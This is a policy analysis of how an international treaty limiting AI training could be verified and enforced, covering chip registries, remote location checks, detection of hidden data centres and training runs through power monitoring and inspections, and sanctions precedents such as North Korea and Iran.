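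A register of training runs would depend on a register of chips. A developer who wanted to hide a run would not declare it, so inspectors would need to know which chips could have done the work. Model weights are the hardest to register. A registry could store a digital fingerprint of each model, a short code computed from the file, but changing a single weight would change the fingerprint. Copying the file also leaves the original in place, so an inspector would find nothing missing.

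### Plutonium and industrial chemicals

The IAEA has decades of experience with this kind of bookkeeping. The operator of a nuclear plant takes stock of its material, usually once a year, and calculates

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Inspectors check the figures with their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to detect movements between visits. They judge any shortfall against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone could make a bomb, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium. The agency aims to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within about a month, because a state could turn it into a weapon in weeks.

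The result is rarely zero, because plutonium sticks to pipes, gets into waste and is hard to measure in solution. If a plant separates eight tonnes a year and measures it with a 1% error, the error is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. In 2003 Japan admitted that 206 kilograms, enough for about 25 bombs, were unaccounted for at its Tokai plant. This was about 3% of all the plutonium the plant had separated since 1977. Later calculations attributed most of the shortfall to waste and radioactive decay, and there is no sign that anyone diverted any plutonium, but explaining the discrepancy took years of work.

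Chips should be easier to account for than plutonium in solution, which inspectors have to measure. Inspectors could count chips one at a time, as they do sealed fuel assemblies. Errors in a chip registry would therefore come from false reports, careless owners and unregistered chips, rather than from measurement.

The Chemical Weapons Convention relies more on declarations. Companies report how much of certain chemicals they make, use or trade, and governments pass the information to the treaty's inspectors. A plant must declare some chemicals if it handles more than a kilogram in a year, and others, which have large civilian markets, only above 30 tonnes. These thresholds spare small users paperwork, as the 16-chip allowance in MIRI's draft treaty would, but they also prevent inspectors from calculating the world's total by adding up the declarations.

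### Crocodile skins and ships

The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES) shows what can go wrong when two countries record the same shipment. It requires permits for trade in more than 40,000 species of animals and plants. Governments report this trade every year, and a public database holds more than 20 million of these records. If Zimbabwe sells crocodile skins to Italy, both countries should report the sale.

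The two reports often don't match. Some governments report what their permits allowed, not what traders shipped, so if an exporter gets a permit for 1,000 skins and sends 600, 400 seem to be missing. A shipment that leaves in December and arrives in January may be recorded in different years. One country may count the skins while the other weighs them, and some reports arrive late or never. These innocent discrepancies make smuggling hard to identify.

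CITES has worked better where the goods are individually marked. In the 1990s its members agreed to put numbered, single-use tags on crocodile skins in international trade. Illegal trade in the skins fell sharply, though the growth of crocodile farms also helped. A chip registry could avoid most of the database's problems by recording each chip instead of yearly totals, and each delivery instead of each permit.

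Merchant ships already have permanent identification numbers, which the International Maritime Organization introduced in 1987 and made compulsory for larger ships in 1996. A ship keeps its number when its name, owner or flag changes, and carries a record of those changes on board.

Ownership is the weak point of ship registration. Shipowners can register in lenient countries, known as flags of convenience, which earn fees by asking foreign owners few questions. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register more than 40% of the world's shipping by tonnage, mostly for owners based elsewhere, many of whom use shell companies. A 1986 UN treaty would have required a genuine link between a ship and its flag, but too few countries joined for it to take effect. Large ships must also broadcast their identity and position by radio, but tankers evading sanctions turn off their transmitters or send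 false positions.

If each government ran its own chip registry, some would probably compete for data centres in the same way. The chips would be in the registry, but nobody could be sure who controlled them. This would defeat any rule that depends on a company's ultimate parent, such as the American export rule of November 2026. An international body could prevent this by keeping one registry and rejecting entries that did not name the real owner.

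### How much would a small error hide?

The accuracy that a registry needs depends on how many chips it takes to break the rule. Take the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in MIRI's draft treaty and a run of 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. At 40% of an H100's 16-bit peak of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, the number of chips needed is

10²⁴ / (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 320 H100s

This is the equivalent of 8 kilograms of plutonium: the significant quantity for a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP and a run of 90 days.

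Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were in operation. A registry that missed 1% of the 20 million would miss 200,000, and

200,000 / 320 = 625 significant quantities

If the limit were 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in the FRONTIER Act, a violator would need a hundred times as many chips, so the same error would hide only about six significant quantities.

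| | Limit of 10²⁴ FLOP | Limit of 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| H100s needed for a 90-day run | 320 | 32,000 |
| Significant quantities hidden by a 1% error | 625 | 6 |
| Error that would hide exactly one | 0.0016% | 0.16% |

Good record-keeping might achieve an error of 0.16%. An error of 0.0016% is one chip in 62,500, and it is hard to imagine a worldwide registry that accurate. For a limit as low as MIRI's, a registry could only be one source of evidence among several.

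The calculation overstates the danger from honest mistakes, because lost chips scattered among thousands of owners cannot easily train anything together. But a cheating government would gather its missing chips in one place. It could also use fewer chips by training for longer, since about 80 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a year. If the parties cut the limit by two-thirds each year to keep up with better algorithms, the significant quantity would fall from 320 chips to about 36 in two years.

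Outside estimates are much too rough to serve as the starting inventory. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes estimates based on earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts' research and news stories. For early 2022, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 147,645 A100s, an older chip, with a 90% interval of 113,423 to 191,482. That interval spans about 24,600 H100-equivalents, or 77 significant quantities, for one model in one quarter. A registry should start from manufacturers' shipping records, which would be far more precise.

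### Chips already sold

Shipping records identify a chip's first buyer, but not whoever has it now. A cooperative American government could fairly quickly register the 71% of capacity that five American companies held at the end of 2025. The other 29% is about 5.8 million H100-equivalents, or some 18,000 significant quantities under the lower limit. It includes restricted chips that smugglers have taken to China, and their owners have good reason not to declare them. An amnesty might bring some of these chips into the registry if the United States let their owners keep them.

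Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence agencies and police in the participating countries search for existing chips. Owners would have to report what they had. Investigators would follow sales records, study public sources, monitor electricity use, encourage whistleblowers and carry out challenge inspections at suspicious sites. The parties would then consolidate the chips into monitored facilities, where inspectors would have continuing physical access, at least at first.

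Some of these methods would work only for large sites. At about 1.4 kilowatts each, 320 H100s need

320 × 1.4 ≈ 450 kilowatts

which is about as much as a few hundred American homes use. Many factories and office buildings use more, and an unusual electricity bill would not give the chips away. The 32,000 H100s in the other example would need 45 megawatts, which is much harder to hide.

A cheaper approach is to register only new chips. Belfield's argument that chips quickly go out of date supports this, as does the growth in sales. Epoch AI notes that the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of all computing power even if chips never wore out. If the stock doubled every year, chips sold before the registry began would be only an eighth of the total after three years.

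As with Belfield's plan, this works better for keeping a country from the frontier than for enforcing a fixed limit on training. The chips sold by the end of 2025 amount to 62,500 significant quantities under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, however many new ones companies make later. Old chips can also become more dangerous. If a tenth of them broke each year while the computation needed for a given capability fell threefold, the capability they could support would still grow by

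0.9 × 3 = 2.7 times a year

The treaty's restrictions on research might slow that growth. But a treaty that stopped companies from training larger models would probably also reduce sales of new chips, so existing chips would remain a large share of the total for longer. MIRI's draft therefore needs the search for existing chips, despite the intrusion and expense. Registering new chips is still the sensible first step, because each year of delay adds millions of chips to the search.

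### Checking a chip's location from a distance

Inspectors cannot visit every data centre often, so engineers have looked for ways to check locations over the internet. The leading method measures how long a chip takes to reply. A server at a known location sends a random number, and the chip signs it with its secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the message has to go both ways, so

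maximum distance in kilometres = 100 × reply time in milliseconds

If a server in Singapore gets a correctly signed reply from a chip within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away and cannot be in mainland China. A slow reply proves much less, because the chip might be far away or the connection might be bad. A chip that does not reply at all could be in Shenzhen, in a broken server, or in a military data centre kept offline for legitimate reasons.

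The check also depends on nobody copying the key. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted it could fake the chip's location, for example by having an ordinary computer in Singapore sign the replies. They think the chips would probably need better protection against tampering first. Where the protection is good enough, the method can reveal a chip's general location without letting foreigners into the building, as visits would require.

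Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared these timed messages, or pings, with alternatives such as video inspections and inventory software. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, favours a central ping system, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. The researchers judge the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and warn that location checks have serious shortcomings that have received too little attention. They expect the checks to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but not to prove where every chip is.

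CSET's plan also includes the core of a registry. A single organisation would know where each chip was supposed to be, even after several resales, and would have to report any that were elsewhere. This organisation could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. Without such a record, a ping might show that a chip was in Malaysia, but not whether it was supposed to be there.

### The Chip Security Act

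The United States is close to making some form of location check compulsory. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the revised version, which would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism for advanced chips exported to, or transferred within, foreign countries. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks for illegal diversion "to the maximum extent practicable". It could consist of inspections, company statements or pings, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an *MIT Technology Review* article.

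Companies might therefore comply without putting anything new in a chip. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections but does not require them to be random or at short notice, so an owner could prepare. This is a fair criticism, although the Commerce Department could fix the problem when it writes the rules. Statements from companies would be the weakest option, since the bill is a response to some companies lying about where their chips are.

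Nvidia's position has shifted. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment.

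Nvidia had already built much of the technology. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* describes it as an optional update that uses the chips' existing security features and the delay in their replies to indicate which country they are in. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said that it would make the software compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Fleet Intelligence then covered just over 100,000 chips, less than 2% of the 6 million that Somala and Bye expected Nvidia to make in 2026 alone. Three days later Nvidia's chief executive told senators that "no company alone can stop smuggling" (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

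On 8 December a senior House Republican released the text of the annual US defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the bill includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and that the House could vote within days. *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (Techkoll, 2026) says the Chip Security Act is one of three chip bills in the text.

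Foster plans to go further with a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced chips. According to Reuters, he had earlier proposed that chips without a valid licence should not start up. This would make a registry much easier to enforce, since a stolen or undeclared chip would be useless, but it would also let whoever issued the licences switch off another country's data centres.

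China already suspects American chips of containing something like this. In the summer of 2025 it summoned Nvidia's representatives over location tracking and other alleged security risks in the H20 (Bloomberg Government, *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says*, 2025). A year later, when Congress moved to add the three chip bills to the defence bill, Beijing called them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

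As drafted in March, the act would not produce a registry that an international body could use. It covers exported chips, so it would leave out those that American companies keep at home, which are most of the world's total. It would cover chips already overseas only if someone moved or resold them, and it would not cover Huawei's chips. A treaty would need the United States to declare its own data centres and China to register the chips that Huawei makes. Neither country would be likely to trust the other's location checks.

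## How would a hidden violation be found?

Even with a complete chip registry, inspectors would have to search for undeclared data centres and find out whether the declared ones are doing anything forbidden. At a declared site they can count the chips, but they may not be able to tell what the chips are computing. Nuclear inspectors call a state's declaration *complete* if it leaves nothing out and *correct* if everything in it is true.

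### What inspectors missed in Iraq

For about twenty years after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect, the IAEA mostly checked whether states' declarations were correct. Its inspectors measured declared material at agreed points in declared buildings and learned little about the rest of each country. Some of Iraq's secret work went on in buildings next to the ones they were inspecting, according to a Brookhaven National Laboratory history, *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (2010).

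After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors sweeping powers in Iraq. In an interview published by PNNL, an American national laboratory, one inspector recalled "dream conditions for verification". But the inspectors still needed to know where to look. Overhead images from other governments led them to an army barracks to which Iraq had moved equipment from a secret enrichment site. Iraq obstructed the visit, then admitted to its enrichment programmes on 7 July.

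Few states would accept such powers in peacetime. The IAEA and its members spent five years negotiating a milder version, the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. According to *Creation of the Model Additional Protocol*, it requires states to declare much more about their nuclear activities, lets the agency question whether a declaration is correct and complete, and lets inspectors visit many more places. Inspectors usually give at least 24 hours' notice, according to Iran Watch's *Is the Additional Protocol Sufficient to Verify Iran's Nuclear Program?*. At undeclared sites, however, they may only take environmental samples. These are still useful because a cloth wiped over a surface can pick up particles of enriched uranium long after the work has stopped. AI training leaves no such residue, so AI inspectors would need more access to an undeclared site than nuclear inspectors have.

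Establishing that a state has hidden nothing takes much longer than checking what it has declared. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 locations. But by June 2026, according to an EU statement to its board, it had concluded for only 75 states that all nuclear material was in peaceful use. It was still evaluating 63 others that had the Additional Protocol in force. The agency also depends on states to keep letting inspectors in. Iran has kept them out of almost all its sites, so they could not reach a conclusion for 2025 about material that includes 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, according to the UK government (2026).

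### The inspection nobody has requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further by letting any party demand a challenge inspection of any site in another party's territory. The accused state has no right to refuse, though three-quarters of the treaty's Executive Council can stop the request by voting to do so within 12 hours. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) points out that no state has ever requested such an inspection.

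Governments have several likely reasons for not requesting an inspection. The accuser has to name a site and a suspected violation, which may reveal how it got the information. The inspected state can cover sensitive equipment, and it has up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country to let them inside the site's perimeter. An inspection that finds nothing makes the accused look innocent and the accuser dishonest. The accused may also demand an inspection in return. Governments have less confrontational options, such as asking for an explanation or sharing evidence with allies. After the Salisbury poisoning in 2018, Britain asked the treaty's experts to identify the nerve agent but did not demand to inspect a site in Russia. The first request also probably becomes a bigger diplomatic event with each year that passes without one.

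The threat of a challenge inspection may have deterred some violations, though nobody can count them. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia made short-notice inspections much less awkward by giving each side a quota of up to 18 a year, which it could use without accusing the other of anything. If an AI treaty also made short-notice inspections routine, they would be more likely to happen when they were needed.

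### Why a good lead is worth hundreds of visits

Suppose that 1% of sites are in breach, and that inspectors recognise a violation whenever they visit one. If they choose *n* sites at random, the chance of finding at least one violation is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each inspection has a 1% chance of encountering a violation, 30 inspections have about a 26% chance of finding at least one. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 300 inspections, or about 600 if inspectors recognise only half of the violations they encounter.

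Now suppose that intelligence lets the inspectors rule out most of the innocent sites, so that 10% of those left are in breach. The same 30 visits have a

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

chance of success. Without the intelligence, that would take more than 300 visits.

The difference is even larger when the violation is rare. If one of 10,000 possible sites is a secret data centre, 30 random visits have a 0.3% chance of finding it, and inspectors would have to visit 9,500 sites for a 95% chance. This case matters most for an AI treaty, because a single site might be enough to do the forbidden training.

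Intelligence can also be wrong. In the months before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, UN inspectors visited sites that American and British intelligence agencies had recommended and found no weapons of mass destruction. Inspectors therefore need to test a tip by visiting the site. Some random inspections are also useful, because a violator who learns what the intelligence agencies watch for could otherwise feel safe.

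### The methods proposed for AI

| Method | What it can show | Readiness | What inspectors would learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Large data centres | In use | The outside of the site |
| Electricity records | Loads that are odd for the building | In use against power theft | Customers' habits |
| Supply records and a chip registry | Missing chips | Under a year | Who owns how much computing power |
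| On-site inspectors | Whether declared chips are present | Under a year | The site's layout and equipment |
| Power sensors | Whether chips are training | Laboratory tests and simulations | Possibly details of the model |
| Network taps | Whether the operator's records match its traffic | Design only | Digital fingerprints of the data |
| Rerunning past work | Whether the operator's records are true | Years of research | Code and weights, unless a secure facility hides them |
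| Interviews and whistleblowers | Anything the staff know | Now | Whatever the staff reveal |

The readiness estimates draw mainly on the catalogue by Scher and Thiergart, who think most of the methods they list need years of development. They also argue that more physical access can often make up for missing technology. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which describes six largely independent layers of verification: security features in chips, network taps, power and other sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They think a violator could probably get around the technical layers until much more research is done, but that the layers that rely on people could start soon.

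### Finding an undeclared data centre

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) say that finding hidden sites is the part of verification most likely to fail as dangerous training needs less computing power. They compare the visible signs of data centres of different sizes. One with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs an array of cooling towers or large chillers, which is unusual for a building of only about 2,000 square metres. One with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre shipping container.

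A program that classifies satellite images identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four smaller ones. This is one public study, and intelligence agencies may do better. But even a 10-megawatt site could reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty in about three days. Satellites would be much more useful for enforcing a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, which the same site would take most of a year to reach.

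Supply records can show that chips are missing without showing where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips (in H100-equivalents) to an owner, but its search, which covered only large sites, has identified the buildings for only about 15% of the total. They guess that a more thorough search would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for, and they think nobody could rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 of them.

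Inspectors could use electricity records to look for smaller sites. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates that 16 H100s with their servers and cooling use about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American homes, so they would stand out on a household meter. About 943,000 American commercial buildings use more than 25 kilowatts on average, but most use much less at night, while AI chips run around the clock. In one sample of 796 buildings averaging over 50 kilowatts, only six had a similarly steady load. If the same proportion held for all 943,000, inspectors could narrow their search to about 7,000.

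Power companies already do something similar. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing electricity at sites that each used about as much power as 16 H100s. The utility compared the power entering parts of its network with the readings on customers' meters and cut the theft by more than 80%. Such searches also intrude on innocent people. Sacramento's utility gave police lists of customers with high consumption, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued.

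Small clusters inside large businesses would not stand out in these records, so Parshall calculates how many random visits it would take to find them. About 235,000 American sites use enough power to conceal 16 chips. A secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 131 clusters of that size running for two years. Inspectors would have a 95% chance of finding at least one if they made about 2,600 visits a year, or about 6,700 on less favourable assumptions. That many visits is feasible, since American workplace-safety inspectors make about 30,000 a year. Spreading the work across more sites gives inspectors more chances to find it and involves more technicians and electricians who might talk.

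Finding a smaller run would take many more visits. At 10²⁵ FLOP, Parshall's estimate rises to between 24,000 and 40,000 visits a year. At 10²⁴ FLOP, two clusters would be enough for the run, and the same method gives about 91,000 visits a year. Under MIRI's draft, finding a cluster would not prove a breach, because a cluster of 16 chips is legal. Inspectors would also have to show that the chips had been used with other chips or in a forbidden run.

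Parshall assumes the electricity data have not been falsified. A government searching for a company's secret cluster could probably trust data from its own utilities, but foreign inspectors looking for a secret government project would be relying on data from the government they suspected. They would need their own meters on the grid, or intelligence from other sources.

### Is a declared site training a model?

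At a declared site, inspectors would first check the chips against the registry. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends that they also check the credentials of everyone representing the company. In one case, a defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.

Training an AI model and running it use the same chips but draw power differently. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip trained models, ran them or did other work. Their software distinguished the three kinds of work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it.

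The researchers then disguised the training in four ways and tested whether software that had learned from any three of the disguises could recognise the fourth. It detected at least 99% of the recordings for three of the disguises but only 48% to 88% for the other. Adding a rule that looked for a brief dip in power when the model updates its weights raised that to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by between 28% and 69%.

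Inspectors can't anticipate every way of disguising forbidden work, so *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a method that needs no examples of it. The software learned what the chip's current looked like when the chip was idle or running a model, and raised an alarm when the pattern changed. It detected all 188 episodes of hidden training in the test, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

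These are impressive results for a single chip and a very small model. At the same rate of false alarms, a data centre with 10,000 chips would have

10,000 / 8.8 ≈ 1,100 false alarms an hour

if each chip had its own sensor. That figure is rough, since it rests on one alarm, and inspectors could ignore alarms that affected only a few chips. A more serious weakness is the recording of permitted work. When Kimpson left some permitted work out of it entirely, constant false alarms exposed the mistake. But when it included training, the monitor could miss hidden training without any sign that something was wrong. Inspectors would have to know exactly what the chips were doing while they made the recording.

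A meter for the whole building would be easier to install. During a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated this and found that a meter taking two readings a second would be enough. The method detected at least 96% of undisguised training within five minutes. Only one of eight disguises worked well, hiding the training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87% of these runs. In small experiments, training with this disguise also needed roughly two to nearly four times as much computation to get the same result.

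Kimpson and colleagues set the five-minute test to give a false alarm in 1% of runs, which would be about three a day at each site. The full-day test had a rate of 0.1% per run. Other equipment with a similar rhythm could also cause false alarms, and nobody has yet tried the method on a real data centre. A pilot at a few willing companies would be a cheap way to test it.

Power sensors reveal far less than a copy of the model would, but Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies in which researchers recovered parts of a model's design or weights from physical signals. A slow meter for the whole building should reveal much less than a fast sensor on each chip.

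Another approach is to make large training runs impractical at sites that only need inference. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing the chips into groups of perhaps 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The slow connections would carry enough data to answer people's questions in text but not to train one large model across the groups. Inspectors could check the wiring and watch it with cameras, without seeing any code. The restriction might prevent permitted work that uses a lot of data, such as generating video, and better methods of distributed training would make it less effective.

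### Checking what the chips did last month

Inspectors also need to know what happened when they were not watching. Scher and Thiergart describe a method in which the operator logs the work done on every chip. Inspectors rerun a sample of that work in a data centre that both sides trust and compare the results. The operator passes if the unexplained chip time is too short for a forbidden run.

An operator of a larger site must account for a larger share of its chips' time to rule out a hidden run. A 90-day run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs about 320 H100s. That is 3.2% of a site with 10,000 of them, so the operator would have to account for nearly 97% of the chips' time. With 100,000 chips, it would have to account for 99.7%.

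The number of records inspectors need to check need not grow with the amount of work a data centre does. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that if an operator has falsified 0.1% of its records, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. They have designed a device that would sit between a data centre and the outside world and make a digital fingerprint of all data passing through. The operator would keep the data, but if inspectors challenged a record, the operator would have to send the matching data to a secure facility, which would report only whether the work complied with the rules.

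Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version of the device in a few months. The device would make it hard to get a finished model out of the data centre without leaving a record, but it would not prevent secret training inside. It would need guards or cameras to ensure the data centre had no other connections. A secure facility for rerunning the work would be harder to build, because it would handle some of the most valuable code in the world and both the United States and China would have to trust it.

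Chips could eventually keep their own records. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could take less than two years to design and test a secure processor that would sit beside each existing chip, inside a tamper-proof box. Here too, each side would need to be convinced that the other had no secret way to control the processor.

### People who know about it

An insider can reveal a project that no satellite or meter would detect. Scher suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI scheme could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. The scheme would need a confidential channel that accepted only reports of violations, because employees might otherwise use it to pass on trade secrets.

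Large conspiracies are harder to keep secret. If 100 people know about a project and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that somebody does is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

But any one person can be far less likely to report a violation in a police state. The Soviet biological weapons agency Biopreparat had tens of thousands of employees, yet about fifteen years passed before a senior scientist defected and described the programme. Whistleblowers are therefore more likely to expose an American company than a secret project run by an authoritarian government.

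Inspectors could also interview researchers and officials, just as the Chemical Weapons Convention lets its inspectors interview staff at the plants they visit. Interviewing people separately can reveal contradictions, and inspectors could ask why a respected scientist has suddenly stopped publishing. Scher also suggests research into better lie detectors. Existing ones are too unreliable to prove anything, and a government could abuse better ones.

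### Research and military sites

Restrictions on research would be the hardest part of MIRI's draft to verify. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing capacity to develop than eight H100 chips provide. Eight chips is half of the draft's 16-chip allowance, and Scher knows of no reliable way to find every cluster that small. Testing whether a method works at a larger scale takes more chips, so inspectors would have a better chance of catching researchers at that stage.

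Known AI companies would be easier to watch. Scher proposes full-time auditors, like the inspectors the American nuclear regulator has stationed at every nuclear power plant since 1978. AI systems could screen a company's code and report only suspected violations, so human inspectors would not have to read the company's secrets. But the inspectors would need to be sure that nobody had tampered with the screening system and that it checked all the code.

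Inspectors might not have to find every researcher. Scher informally guesses that making the research illegal would cut it to 1–10% of its former level. If progress slowed in proportion, a hundredfold reduction in the computation needed for a given capability would take about 42 years at the 10% level, instead of 4.2. Progress would probably slow by less, because the most determined or talented people might carry on. The estimate would be much less reassuring if AI systems could do the research, because a violator could run many copies of them with no human staff to interview.

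*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if training across scattered sites keeps becoming more efficient, large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade. Satellite images and building meters would then be much less useful, and inspectors would depend more on chip records and informants.

At military sites, inspectors may know exactly where the chips are and still not be allowed near them. The United States, for example, excluded activities of direct national security significance when it accepted the Additional Protocol. Some access is possible, though. Under New START, American and Russian inspectors counted the warheads on each other's missiles while covers hid the designs. Inspectors could similarly count the chips in a military data centre without learning what they were for. Checking whether the chips were training a forbidden model would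 be much more intrusive, because the same chips might be analysing intelligence or planning operations.

Koopmanschap and Barten describe a fallback in MIRI's draft for when inspectors cannot verify what some chips are doing. The owner has to switch the chips off, and the inspectors make sure they stay off. This would reveal no military secrets, but few armed forces would agree to it for computers they relied on.

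## What would happen to a state that broke the rules?

Governments that catch a violator can respond in many ways, from raising the matter privately to launching an air strike. They have used nearly all of these responses against states suspected of making nuclear or chemical weapons.

| Response | Who decides | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Any party with a concern | The treaty |
| Formal finding of a breach | The treaty's governing council | The treaty |
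| Loss of benefits, such as votes or technical help | The council or a conference of all parties | The treaty |
| Trade restrictions and national sanctions | Each government, or a group such as the EU | National law, within the limits of trade agreements |
| UN sanctions | The Security Council | Article 41 of the UN Charter |
| Sabotage | One government, usually in secret | Usually none |
| Military force | The Security Council, or a state defending itself | Articles 42 and 51 of the UN Charter |

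The IAEA's own penalties are mild. Its 35-member board can cut off technical help, and a conference of all its members can suspend a state's privileges by a two-thirds vote if the board recommends it. For anything harsher, the board has to report the breach to the UN Security Council, whose sanctions bind every UN member. Sanctions need nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France, so the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, could each block sanctions against themselves.

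An AI treaty could withdraw more valuable benefits, such as access to chips and foreign models. It could also restrict trade with countries that never joined, as the ozone treaty did. These penalties would hurt a country that imports its chips far more than one that makes them.

### When is force legal?

The UN Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against each other, with two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force once it has found a threat to the peace. It has interpreted that phrase broadly enough to cover the 2014 Ebola epidemic, so it could probably apply it to dangerous AI. States also keep the right to defend themselves "if an armed attack occurs".

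Many lawyers think self-defence includes stopping an attack that is about to happen, but far fewer think it includes destroying something that might become dangerous in a year or two. In June 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor and argued that Iraq would have used it to make nuclear weapons. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid.

MIRI's draft agreement relies on self-defence. Scher and colleagues argue that the speed and scale of the threat from superintelligence may require states to act first. This argument is weak under present law because training a model is not an armed attack. States that joined the agreement could perhaps consent in advance to some actions on their own territory, though lawyers disagree about how far such consent can go. A treaty cannot take away the rights of a state that never joined it, and the UN Charter overrides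 any treaty that conflicts with it. Bombing a non-party's data centre would therefore probably be illegal without Security Council approval.

Sabotage could also break the law, because a cyberattack that wrecks machinery can count as a use of force, much as a bomb would. A state injured by a breach may respond with countermeasures, which are acts that would normally be illegal, such as suspending a trade agreement. Countermeasures must not involve force.

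### North Korea

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and first let inspectors check its nuclear material in 1992. They soon found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it gave notice that it would leave the treaty. The IAEA's board reported the breach to the Security Council on 1 April. In May the Council asked North Korea to reconsider but threatened no penalty. China, which opposed sanctions, abstained.

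North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect. The following year the United States considered bombing the Yongbyon reactor site, but a war could have devastated Seoul. In October 1994 the United States instead promised fuel oil and help with two power reactors if North Korea froze its plutonium programme.

The freeze lasted eight years and collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, because it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. The IAEA reported the case to the Security Council again in February. The Council imposed no sanctions until 14 October 2006, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test.

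Scher and colleagues cite those sanctions as a precedent for punishing a state after it has left a treaty, but accept that the sanctions did not stop the programme. North Korea has tested five more bombs since. Russia and China voted for several rounds of harsher sanctions up to 2017, then vetoed a new round in 2022. In 2024 a Russian veto ended the UN panel that monitored the existing sanctions.

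The 1994 bargain delayed North Korea's plutonium programme far more than any penalty did. The UN imposed its sanctions after North Korea had built the bomb, when giving it up would have been a much greater sacrifice than not building it.

### Iran

In August 2002 an exile group revealed that Iran was building a secret enrichment plant at Natanz. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council the following February. The first UN sanctions came on 23 December 2006, more than four years after the revelation. Iran went on adding centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and had about 19,000 by 2013. But it lost much of its oil income after the United States and the EU imposed their own, harsher sanctions in 2012.

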